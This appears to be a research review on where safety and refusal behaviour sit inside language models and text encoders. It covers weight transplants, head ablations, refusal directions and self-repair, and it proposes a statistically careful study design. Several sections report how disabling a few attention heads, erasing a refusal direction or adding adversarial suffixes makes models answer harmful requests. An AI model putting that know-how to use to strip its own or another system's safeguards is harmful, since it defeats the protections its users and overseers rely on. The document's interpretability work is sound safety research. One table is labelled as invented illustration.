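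The test prompts were up to 30 requests per benchmark that the safety-trained model had refused and the model without safety training had answered. The results are easy to read because the first model refuses every prompt and the second refuses none, by construction. However, the percentages apply only to requests selected this way, and with 30 prompts, each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Zong and colleagues repeated part of the work with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

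The two models in a pair should differ only in their safety training. According to the paper, the safety-trained model in the second pair came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. If its counterpart is the plain base model, the transplanted weights also include the effects of general instruction tuning, which may have caused some of the refusals.

Another difficulty is that the components differ in size. In BERT, the MLP holds two thirds of each layer's weights, so transplanting all the MLPs copies more weights than transplanting all the attention matrices. A failed transplant is also hard to interpret, because the copied part may need another part that was not copied, as a query layer needs its key layer.

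*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes copying weights between two models, which shows where training made a change, from copying activations while both models process the same prompt, which shows where a signal takes effect. Suppose safety training changed an MLP in layer 5, and an unchanged head in layer 9 passes the resulting signal on. Copying the head's activations into the model without safety training could produce the behaviour, but copying the head's weights would do nothing, because they are the same in both models.

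### A study of the claim

These methods could be combined to test whether a particular query, key or value layer implements an encoder's safety behaviour. The encoder should already have such a behaviour, like SafeCLIP, which makes a generator's images safer. In each run, the researcher replaces the layer's output with its average or with its output for another prompt, without changing the stored weights. The outcome is the share of images that a classifier labels unsafe.

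The generator and its settings have to stay the same throughout. Friedrich and colleagues retrained their generator for each encoder, so their percentages for CLIP and SafeCLIP can't serve as the baseline here. But a fixed generator has learned to use the vectors of an intact encoder, and when those vectors change it may draw nonsense, such as grey noise, which a classifier would label as safe.

The prompts should come in pairs with the same wording:

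- "A boxer hits a bag beside a boy"
- "A boxer hits a boy beside a bag"

Pairs like this also have the same number of tokens, which makes it easy to patch one position at a time. A few such patterns wouldn't represent harmful prompts in general. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends testing several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary between them.

Each prompt needs several seeds, because the same prompt can produce a safe image with one and an unsafe image with another. Using the same seeds in every condition prevents chance differences between seeds from looking like an effect of the layer. More seeds don't replace more prompts, however, since images from one prompt tend to resemble each other. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple bound on the number of independent tests needed to estimate a rate to within ε:

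n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 0.05 and ε at 5 percentage points, the study needs 738 prompts. The bound assumes the worst case, and methods that adapt to the actual variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. The bound also assumes that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance and doesn't stop when the result looks favourable.

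More than one classifier should score the images, because the four in Friedrich and colleagues' study disagreed widely. A separate measure should check how well images from harmless prompts still match those prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) does something similar for chat models. It uses a classifier to score an intervention's effects on related prompts and a general knowledge test to detect wider damage.

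Finally, the study needs a random control, because changing any part of an encoder is likely to change some images. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) requires the random components to match the chosen ones in number, kind and layer. This is easy for single heads, but each transformer layer has only one value layer, so the best available control for a whole value layer is one from another transformer layer. Chosen layers can have a much larger effect than random ones. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), three chosen layers in OLMo, an open language model, scored 0.69 on a measure of how much behaviour they transferred, while three random layers scored at most 0.17.

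Patching needs a further control, since inserting activations from any other prompt might disturb the encoder. *What Would Falsify It?* controls for this by comparing activations from two sources. To test for safety behaviour, one could patch a harmful prompt's run with activations from a harmless prompt, and separately with activations from a different harmful prompt. Only the difference between the two effects is related to harm.

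### Specificity

Specificity can be defined as the effect on harmful prompts minus the effect on harmless ones, after subtracting the effect of the random control from each:

specificity = (E_harmful − R_harmful) − (E_harmless − R_harmless)

E is the change in the share of unsafe images when the researcher replaces the chosen layer's output, and R is the average change for randomly chosen layers of the same kind. The following numbers are invented.

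| Condition | Unsafe images, harmful prompts | Unsafe images, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder unchanged | 10% | 2% |
| Random layer replaced | 13% | 4% |
| Layer A replaced | 24% | 5% |
| Layer B replaced | 24% | 15% |

For harmful prompts, replacing layer A's output raises the unsafe share by 14 points and replacing a random layer's output raises it by 3, so the net effect is 11 points. For harmless prompts, the increases are 3 and 2 points, so the net effect is 1 point. Layer A's specificity is the difference between these net effects, 10 points.

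Layer B has the same effect on harmful prompts, but its net effect on harmless prompts is 13 − 2 = 11 points, so its specificity is zero. This could happen if layer B encodes who does what to whom. Without it, the generator might draw the boxer hitting the boy when the prompt mentions hitting a bag. A study that used only harmful prompts would have found the two layers equally important for safety.

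The figures for the unchanged encoder cancel out of the formula, but they are still worth reporting because they show how much damage the random replacements did. If replacing a random layer ruined most of the pictures, comparing other results with it would mean very little.

Percentage points can also be misleading when the two kinds of prompt start from very different rates, because a rate of 4% has little room to fall. One remedy is to repeat the calculation with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of unsafe images. For layer A, the rise from 13% to 24% becomes 0.75 and the rise from 4% to 5% becomes 0.23. The specificity is still positive, but the effect on harmful prompts is about 3 times as large as the effect on harmless ones, compared with 11 times in percentage points. If the specificity were positive on one scale and negative on the other, the result would be too fragile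 to rely on.

### Testing many layers at once

An encoder with 36 transformer layers has 36 × 3 = 108 query, key and value layers. Suppose none of them has a specific effect on safety, and a researcher tests each one at the usual 5% significance level. On average, 108 × 0.05 = 5.4 of them will look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be over 99%.

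*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT text encoder with random weights, which had never been trained. Tests of many components of the hidden states at every layer, using 300 sentences from film reviews, found some that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

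The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 108 tests, the threshold is 0.05/108, or about 0.00046, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. If each test sets one matrix to zero in an encoder without biases, zeroing a query layer gives the same result as zeroing its paired key layer. That leaves at most 72 different tests, and the threshold rises to about 0.00069.

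*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected its 16 tests with the Holm method, which controls the same risk as Bonferroni but is somewhat less strict. Seven tests were significant before the correction and six after it. The one that dropped out was a negative control, where the researchers had expected no effect.

Comparing the chosen query layer with random ones can't produce a p-value below a threshold of 0.00046. There are only 35 other query layers, so even if the chosen one has the largest effect, the p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. The comparison can show whether the layer is unusual, but meeting the threshold requires consistent results across many prompts.

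Choosing the layers on one set of prompts and testing them on another is usually better. A researcher could measure all 108 layers on the first set, pick the three with the highest specificity, and test only those three on the second set, with a threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.017. The second set also gives a fairer estimate of the effect sizes. If none of the 108 layers had any real effect and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate in the first set would still average about 5 points, but the same layer's estimate on new prompts would average zero.

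The two sets should be separated before anyone sees a result. *ObserverBench* (2026) divided 3,072 prompts into sets, including ones for discovery, confirmation and a final test, before scoring them. It also required the model to reach 95% accuracy on the task. When the model reached only 92.97%, the researchers stopped the first version of the experiment before looking at any intervention results.

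A layer may fail the corrected test because the study used too few prompts, so failing doesn't show that the layer has no effect. To argue that a layer doesn't matter, a researcher would have to report a confidence interval for its specificity and show that the upper end is too small to be important.

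## What have experiments on attention layers found?

Experiments on chat models have found that refusal can depend heavily on a few attention heads. However, copying a safety-trained model's attention weights into a counterpart without safety training transfers little refusal, while copying the MLP weights transfers much more. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the query, key and value layers of a text encoder matter for safety. The closest result is about how CLIP's text encoder processes the names of artists and objects.

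### Knowledge in CLIP's text encoder

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing, a noise-based form of activation patching, to find out where Stable Diffusion stores knowledge of what things look like. They first generated a picture from a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh". Then they added random noise to the embeddings of "van gogh", which spoiled the style. Finally, they kept the noise but replaced one layer's output with its output from the first run, and checked whether the style came back.

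The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 transformer layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, so there were 24 parts to test. The 1,344 captions described objects, styles, colours and actions. A part counted as causal if restoring it raised the CLIP score between the picture and its caption above a threshold based on human ratings.

Of the 24 parts, only the first attention layer passed, at the last token of the noisy words. The result was the same for all four kinds of caption and for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Similar experiments on language models had mostly pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

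However, the method may favour early layers. The noise enters through the embeddings, which the first attention layer is the first to process. Restoring that layer's output gives every later layer a cleaner input, while restoring a later part happens after the noise has spread. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with word swaps in GPT-2 is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single sharp peak.

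Basu and colleagues also edited the weights of the first attention layer, to see whether the knowledge would change with them. The edit affected only the output projection. Let *k* be the vector that attention has gathered for "Van Gogh" just before the output projection, and *v* the vector that the original projection W′ would write for a substitute caption. The new projection W minimises

Σ‖Wk_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

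where the sum runs over the pairs of captions. The first term makes the encoder treat each name like its substitute, and the second keeps W close to the original, with λ setting the balance. With a single pair, the solution gives

Wk = (‖k‖²v + λW′k)/(‖k‖² + λ)

This is a weighted average of the substitute's output and the old output. The edit has no effect on vectors at right angles to *k*, which helps explain how it could remove Van Gogh's style and leave Monet's almost unchanged.

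The edit worked in the first attention layer but changed the pictures little in the other eleven. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. But the prompt "Starry night painting" bypassed the removal of Van Gogh, and after an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. Evidently, the generator could still draw these things when the prompt referred to them in other words.

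This result has two limits as evidence for the claim about safety. The experiment edited the output projection and left the query, key and value layers unchanged. More importantly, it tested knowledge. An encoder has to give a generator information about what a gun looks like whether or not it treats prompts about guns differently from prompts about vases, and none of the captions tested for that difference.

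The result also didn't hold for all generators. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing and found no single causal part in the text encoders of SD-XL, which has two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that such a part appears only when a generator uses a CLIP encoder by itself. In SD-XL, this may be because repairing a layer in one encoder leaves the other encoder's vectors noisy. T5 is bidirectional, so noise on one word can reach all the others in the first layer, and repairing one position after that may be too late.

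The same paper found more consistent locations in the image generators. The researchers fed a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the vectors of a different prompt, for example one without the artist's name. In SD-XL, which has 70 such layers, changing the input to three of them was enough to alter the style, and changing the input to five altered the objects. The key and value matrices in these layers belong to the generator. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, with one group of layers controlling pictures of the British monarch and another those of the US president.

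### Single heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna

The best evidence that attention matters for refusal comes from two chat models released in 2023. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, a chat model other developers made from Llama 2. Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, or 1,024 in total.

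They disabled heads either by shrinking the query or key weights almost to zero, which flattens the attention to equal weights, or by shrinking the value weights, which removes nearly all of the head's output. For each harmful prompt, they scored every head by how much disabling it changed the model's predictions for the next token:

score = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/p′(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the intact model assigns to token *t*, p′(t) is the probability after the change, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is zero if the change makes no difference. Since the intact model usually starts a refusal, a high score suggests that the head supports refusing.

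Flattening the highest-scoring head raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama 2 answered from 4% to 64%, on average over three sets of prompts. In Vicuna, the share rose from 27% to 55%. These are large effects for a single head, whose query layer holds less than 0.01% of Llama 2's weights.

Zhou and colleagues chose the head separately for each prompt, so these figures don't all refer to one "safety head". They therefore ran a second search for a head that mattered across a set of prompts, measuring how much disabling each head changed the hidden states. The table gives the rise in harmful answers, in percentage points, after disabling one head.

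| Model | Choice of head | Prompt set | Attention flattened | Values shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | separate for each prompt | MaliciousInstruct | +66 | +7 |
| Llama 2 | separate for each prompt | JailbreakBench | +62 | +3 |
| Llama 2 | same for all prompts | MaliciousInstruct | +63 | +1 |
| Llama 2 | same for all prompts | JailbreakBench | +58 | −1 |
| Vicuna | separate for each prompt | MaliciousInstruct | +17 | +15 |
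| Vicuna | separate for each prompt | JailbreakBench | +30 | +9 |
| Vicuna | same for all prompts | MaliciousInstruct | +13 | +11 |
| Vicuna | same for all prompts | JailbreakBench | +24 | +16 |

In Llama 2, one fixed head had almost as much effect as a head chosen for each prompt. When the researchers flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn, most made hardly any difference, so the effect depends on which head is flattened. In Vicuna, the effects were much smaller.

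The contrast between flattened attention and shrunken values is strange, because flattening a head's attention can't remove more information than removing its output does. In the "kill the neighbour" example, setting W_V to zero did at least as much damage as setting W_Q to zero. Zhou and colleagues argue that the head picks out the crucial parts of the prompt, and that other components can often compensate for a head whose output has disappeared. Alternatively, the flattened head may disrupt refusal by outputting an average over the whole prompt, which later layers may not normally receive from it and may process incorrectly. In that case, refusal in Llama 2 would be sensitive to a disturbance at this head, but the head wouldn't necessarily be detecting harm.

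The comparison may also involve different heads, because in Llama 2 the ten heads that scored highest under flattening hardly overlapped with the ten that scored highest under shrinking. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the query layer from those of the key layer.

The method for counting harmful answers adds some uncertainty. A program checked each reply for words typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and also for "illegal" and "However". A reply without any of them counted as harmful unless it was very short or repetitive. This would miss some harmful answers and include some that were just confused. The prompts also lacked Llama 2's chat template. With that template and its standard system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful prompts, and disabling a head raised the share it answered to more than 30%.

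Disabling the safety heads did little harm to general ability. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 2 five standard tests of reading and reasoning after disabling the heads. When they did this by flattening the heads' attention, the model typically scored higher than versions made smaller by two established pruning methods. This suggests that the heads do something fairly specific. But in all five tests the model only has to choose between given answers, so the scores would hardly reveal damage to longer replies. Disabling more than about three heads at once sometimes made the model produce meaningless text, which the researchers counted as safe.

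### What happens when attention returns to its pre-trained state

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna share many of their highest-scoring heads, although different developers tuned them. Both started from the same pre-trained model, so the heads may have acquired their role before any safety training.

Zhou and colleagues gave the Llama 2 chat model the attention weights of the pre-trained Llama 2 and left its other weights unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model. So Llama 2's refusals depended on its attention heads, but hardly on how safety training had changed them. Similarly, if the attention layers of a chat model used as a text encoder turned out to be important for some safety behaviour, they might be just as important in the version without safety training.

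### Copying weights into a model without safety training

Zong and colleagues tested which weights would transfer refusal to a model that lacked it. They used two pairs of models. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, and its safety-trained counterpart, RealSafe-R1-7B. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a safety-tuned relative. The table shows the number of refusals after each transplant, out of 30 harmful prompts from each of three collections. The last column shows the number of refusals of harmless prompts from TwinPrompt.

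| Model pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | all attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek | all MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 | 11 of 30 |
| DeepSeek | first half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek | second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 1 of 30 |
| Llama | all attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama | all MLPs | 21 | 4 | 17 | 0 of 5 |
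| Llama | first half of the layers | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama | second half of the layers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

"All attention" includes the output projections as well as the query, key and value layers. In every column for harmful prompts, copying the MLPs produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention. In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers accounted for most of the refusal, but in the DeepSeek pair the second half accounted for at least as much as the first.

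Zong and colleagues used a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for the DeepSeek pair only. Copying the attention weights led to refusals of 8 harmful and 2 harmless prompts, while copying the MLPs led to refusals of 61 harmful and 33 harmless prompts. The gap on harmful prompts is far too wide to be chance, as the 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 15% for attention and 51% to 70% for the MLPs.

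The safety-trained model itself refuses all 100 of these harmless prompts, and a perfect copy would too, so those 33 refusals don't necessarily mean that the transplant went wrong. The MLPs evidently carried over some of the model's mistakes along with its refusals of harmful requests. Transplanting the second half of the layers, both attention and MLPs, produced 44 refusals of harmful prompts and only 7 of harmless ones.

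### Are the MLPs just bigger?

The MLPs' advantage may simply reflect their size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has hidden states of 3,584 numbers, keys and values with a total width of 512, and three MLP matrices per layer, each 3,584 by 18,944. For one layer, this gives

attention: 2 × 3,584² + 2 × 3,584 × 512 ≈ 29.4 million weights

MLP: 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 ≈ 203.7 million weights

The MLPs therefore hold 6.9 times as many weights as attention, and they led to 7.6 times as many refusals in the larger test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 41.9 million attention weights and 176.2 million MLP weights per layer, a ratio of 4.2.

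Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, which allows a fairer comparison with attention. In the DeepSeek pair, one such block holds about 815 million weights, and all 28 layers of attention hold about 822 million. On 100 harmful prompts, copying each of the seven blocks led to between 4 and 13 refusals. Copying all the attention weights led to 8, close to the average for a block.

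The smaller tests had similar results. In the DeepSeek pair, attention produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals, and the average MLP block produced 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7. In the Llama pair, all the attention weights together are about as large as two MLP blocks. They produced 5, 0 and 0 refusals, compared with 4, 1 and 2 for the first two blocks that a step-by-step search selected.

In these two pairs, the MLPs do not clearly carry more transferable refusal per weight than attention does, so the results give no reason to think that MLPs are better suited to storing refusal. The MLPs still carry most of the transferable refusal in total, which counts against the idea that refusal is located mainly in the query, key and value layers. The number of weights is only a rough measure of size, since safety training may have changed some matrices much more than others.

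### How MLP blocks combine

To see how the blocks work together, Zong and colleagues started from the model without safety training and added MLP blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the most refusals. Out of 100 harmful prompts, the DeepSeek model refused 13 with one block, then 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the next five were added. Adding a seventh reduced the number to 61. In five of the six searches on the smaller sets, adding a block also reduced refusals at least once.

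Zong and colleagues conclude that using some of the blocks can work better than using all of them, but the evidence is weak. Even if only three replies changed between six and seven blocks, all in the same direction, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. The largest drop in the smaller tests, from 24 refusals to 19, would give 0.06 at best. Small declines near the end are to be expected, because the models generated their replies with some randomness and the search added the most useful block first, leaving the least useful one until last. With six blocks, the paper also reports fewer refusals of harmless prompts (23 instead of 33), but it lists a different order of blocks for those prompts, so the 64 and the 23 seem to come from different sets of six.

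The data provide better evidence that blocks depend on each other. When Zong and colleagues copied the eight blocks in the Llama pair separately, the blocks produced a total of only 3 refusals on TwinPrompt. Copied together, they produced 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. A researcher who tested the Llama blocks only one by one would have concluded that MLPs hardly matter. In the DeepSeek pair, the separate effects on TwinPrompt added up to 25, more than the 19 for all seven blocks together.

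All six searches on the smaller sets selected layers 8 to 11 first. In two of them, this block tied with others on refusals and was selected because it produced more replies that were safe in some other way. With 100 prompts, it produced 13 refusals, only two more than the next-best block. The block lies within the "safety layers" that Li and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Llama 3 by scaling weights, and agreement between such different methods makes the location somewhat more credible.

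Experiments that remove weights instead of copying them also point to the MLPs. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights that matter for safety but not for general usefulness. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, these made up about 3% of the weights, and safety and usefulness were easier to tell apart in MLPs than in attention. If so, an attention layer is less likely than an MLP to meet the strictest version of the claim, that a layer produces safety behaviour and does little else.

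### Refusal heads in reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 found attention heads that affect refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In one study, the heads reduce refusal.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from hidden states and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark its end. Safer models showed little or no drop.

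To find the cause of the drop, they took each head's output at that position, passed it through the output projection and multiplied it by the probe's weights. A few heads pushed strongly away from refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads, by the paper's count, reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Before this, two of the models had given harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of JailbreakBench requests.

The probe may have learned to recognise harmful content or its typical wording rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence because it is a change in the models' output.

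Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found heads that support refusal in Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning and 15.4% without. When reasoning is off, the template contains an empty reasoning section, and certain heads, mostly in the lower layers, attended strongly to it when the model was about to refuse. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal in the hidden states more than disabling random heads did. This was a useful check because the researchers had chosen the heads by their attention patterns, but the effect was again measured with a probe.

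These heads act at tokens after the user's prompt, so their output never reaches an image generator that receives only the vectors of the prompt's tokens.

### Why the results can agree

Zhou and colleagues tested something different from Zong and colleagues, although the first group's results seem to support a role for attention in refusal and the second group's seem to contradict it. Suppose a model acquired a head during pre-training that links verbs with their objects. Safety training then changed only a later MLP, which now triggers a refusal when the verb is "kill" and the object is a person. The table compares this hypothetical model with the experiments.

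| Model tested | Refusal in the imaginary model | Result in real models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained, with the head's attention flattened | disappears | Zhou and colleagues: Llama 2's harmful answers rise from 4% to 64% |
| Safety-trained MLPs, attention without safety training | remains | Zhou and colleagues: nearly as safe as before; Zong and colleagues: 61 refusals of 100 |
| Safety-trained attention, MLPs without safety training | absent | Zong and colleagues: 8 refusals of 100 |

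Refusal in the imaginary model depends on the head, but the head's weights aren't enough to produce refusal in another model, which already has the same head but lacks the MLP. Zhou and colleagues' main experiment tested dependence, while Zong and colleagues tested whether a set of weights was sufficient.

The match is imperfect because the imaginary model would still refuse everything with its original attention weights, while the DeepSeek model with safety-trained MLPs failed to refuse 39 of the 100 harmful prompts. Some of DeepSeek's refusals probably depended on changes that safety training made outside the MLPs, most likely in the attention layers. Llama 2 Chat seems to have relied less on such changes.

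The studies also chose different components. Zhou and colleagues searched 1,024 heads for the most influential ones, while Zong and colleagues moved every head in the model at once. The result of a search depends on how researchers rank the heads. For example, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reportedly disabled up to 20 top-ranked heads but reversed at most one refusal per model.

Even in a single model, the results depend on the choice of experiment. Yin and colleagues observed the drop in the refusal signal in models including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, into which Zong and colleagues copied the attention weights of its safety-trained counterpart. The copied weights brought only 8 refusals in 100, which is surprising if a few of the model's heads suppress refusal. Safety training may have left those heads unchanged and strengthened refusal elsewhere, so disabling a head can change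 a model's behaviour in a way that its training did not.

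## Why does one layer rarely correspond to one behaviour?

Most behaviours draw on many layers, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream and every later layer can read from it. Each layer also has many other functions, and if a researcher disables one, others often partly compensate. Refusal, the best-studied example, seems to depend on a small number of directions in the hidden states, but a direction isn't the same as a layer, and the number of components involved depends on the model's training.

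### Many layers contribute to one signal

As Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out, a token's final hidden state is the sum of its embedding and everything that the layers have added:

z = e + Σ(a_l + m_l)

Here *e* is the embedding, and *a_l* and *m_l* are the outputs of the attention and the MLP in layer *l*. If a filter measures harmfulness as the dot product of *z* with a direction *r*, the score is a sum as well:

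r·z = r·e + Σ(r·a_l + r·m_l)

Suppose four layers each add 1 to a harmful prompt's score, nothing else adds to it, and the filter rejects prompts that score above 2.5. Disabling one layer leaves a score of 3, so the filter still rejects the prompt and none of the four layers seems necessary. Disabling any two leaves a score of 2, and the filter accepts the prompt. If the threshold were 3.5, disabling any one layer would make the filter accept the prompt, so all four would seem necessary.

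In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests in a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. When an adversarial suffix (text constructed to prevent refusals) followed the request, these heads attended more to the suffix and less to the request, and contributed much less to the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length didn't have this effect. The test covered only one suffix and one model, but it shows that several heads can supply the same signal.

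Several later components can also use the same signal for different purposes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness direction affected both whether a model refused and how it answered a question about harm. Disabling a layer that supplies such a signal could change both behaviours.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being a question, being in French or mentioning a weapon. A model probably needs far more features than the 768 numbers in one of BERT's hidden states. Many researchers think models use superposition, which means giving features directions that aren't quite at right angles so that the model can store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks by training them on artificial data in which each feature was rarely active.

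Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. Suppose features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only A is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later component that treats negative values as zero gets the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

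Overlap between directions also makes it difficult to change one concept without affecting another. Suppose direction A stands for violence and direction B for medicine. If an experimenter erases A from every hidden state, the reading for B on a purely medical text falls from 1 to 0.75. In 768 dimensions the drop would be much smaller, because two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.036.

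Disabling a layer removes far more than one direction. If an attention head's value vectors have 64 numbers each, everything the head copies has to pass through those 64 numbers, which could carry many more than 64 features through superposition. Setting the head's W_V to zero deletes all of those features, whether or not they relate to safety.

Even a direction chosen for its link to refusal can carry other information. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated refusal directions from text prompts and applied them to three models that also accept images. In Gemma 3, harmful and harmless images both produced hidden states that pointed strongly along the refusal direction, apparently because the direction also reflected the presence of an image. Amplifying the direction at layer 10 made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images.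 Subtracting the average hidden state of randomly coloured images made harmful and harmless images much easier to tell apart. Superposition could explain this overlap, but so could the method, because a direction calculated from text alone was not chosen to ignore images.

### Other layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer can cause a later one to contribute more. They studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts for it to complete with a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete played. They disabled a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer.

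When one layer was disabled, other layers compensated in two ways. Some attention layers increased their contribution, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. Together, these changes offset about 70% of the loss when the disabled layer was in the middle of the model. If such a layer normally contributed 2.0 to the answer's score, disabling it would lower the score by only about 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the final score would therefore underestimate the layer's normal contribution by about 70%.

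Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct next word's score minus the change expected from losing the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

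Part of the compensation comes from normalisation, which divides the final hidden state by a factor proportional to its length. Disabling a head often makes the hidden state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the factor before and S′ the factor afterwards, then for a head in the last layer

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

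Suppose the old score is 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Text encoders also normalise their hidden states, so the same effect should occur in them.

Neither study measured safety behaviour, and the evidence of compensation in refusal is more limited. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), which found refusal features that stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed. If an experiment disabled only the earlier features, the later ones could keep the model refusing.

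*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed attention heads from translation models and from a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single head usually caused no significant drop in test scores. Many heads could also be removed together, but most had to stay to avoid a catastrophic drop. The small effect of removing one head doesn't necessarily mean that other heads changed what they did. Several heads may have supplied the same information from the start, or the removed head may have been useless for the task. The translation models were much more sensitive to removing heads from the attention through which the decoder reads the encoder's output than from the attention within either part.

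### How many refusal directions are there?

The strongest case for a compact mechanism comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they calculated the differences between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions at the prompt's closing tokens. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they selected the one that affected refusal most with the fewest side effects. Removing this direction from the hidden states sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

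Erasing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The direction is much closer to a specific mechanism than anything researchers have found by disabling whole layers.

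However, one direction didn't account for all refusals. With that direction erased, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in one benchmark, but to only 4.4% when given its standard system prompt. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" and note that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for other directions with the same effects. They used gradient descent, which adjusts a direction in small steps, instead of averaging hidden states. These directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than the difference of means did, so the difference of means probably includes some information unrelated to refusal.

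They also found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_nb_n

where the *b*s are at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in a cone were weak when it had more dimensions.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a single later unit adds the first two components of the hidden state and triggers a refusal if the total is high enough. Increasing either component, or both in any proportion, would then cause a refusal, so infinitely many directions would work through the same mechanism.

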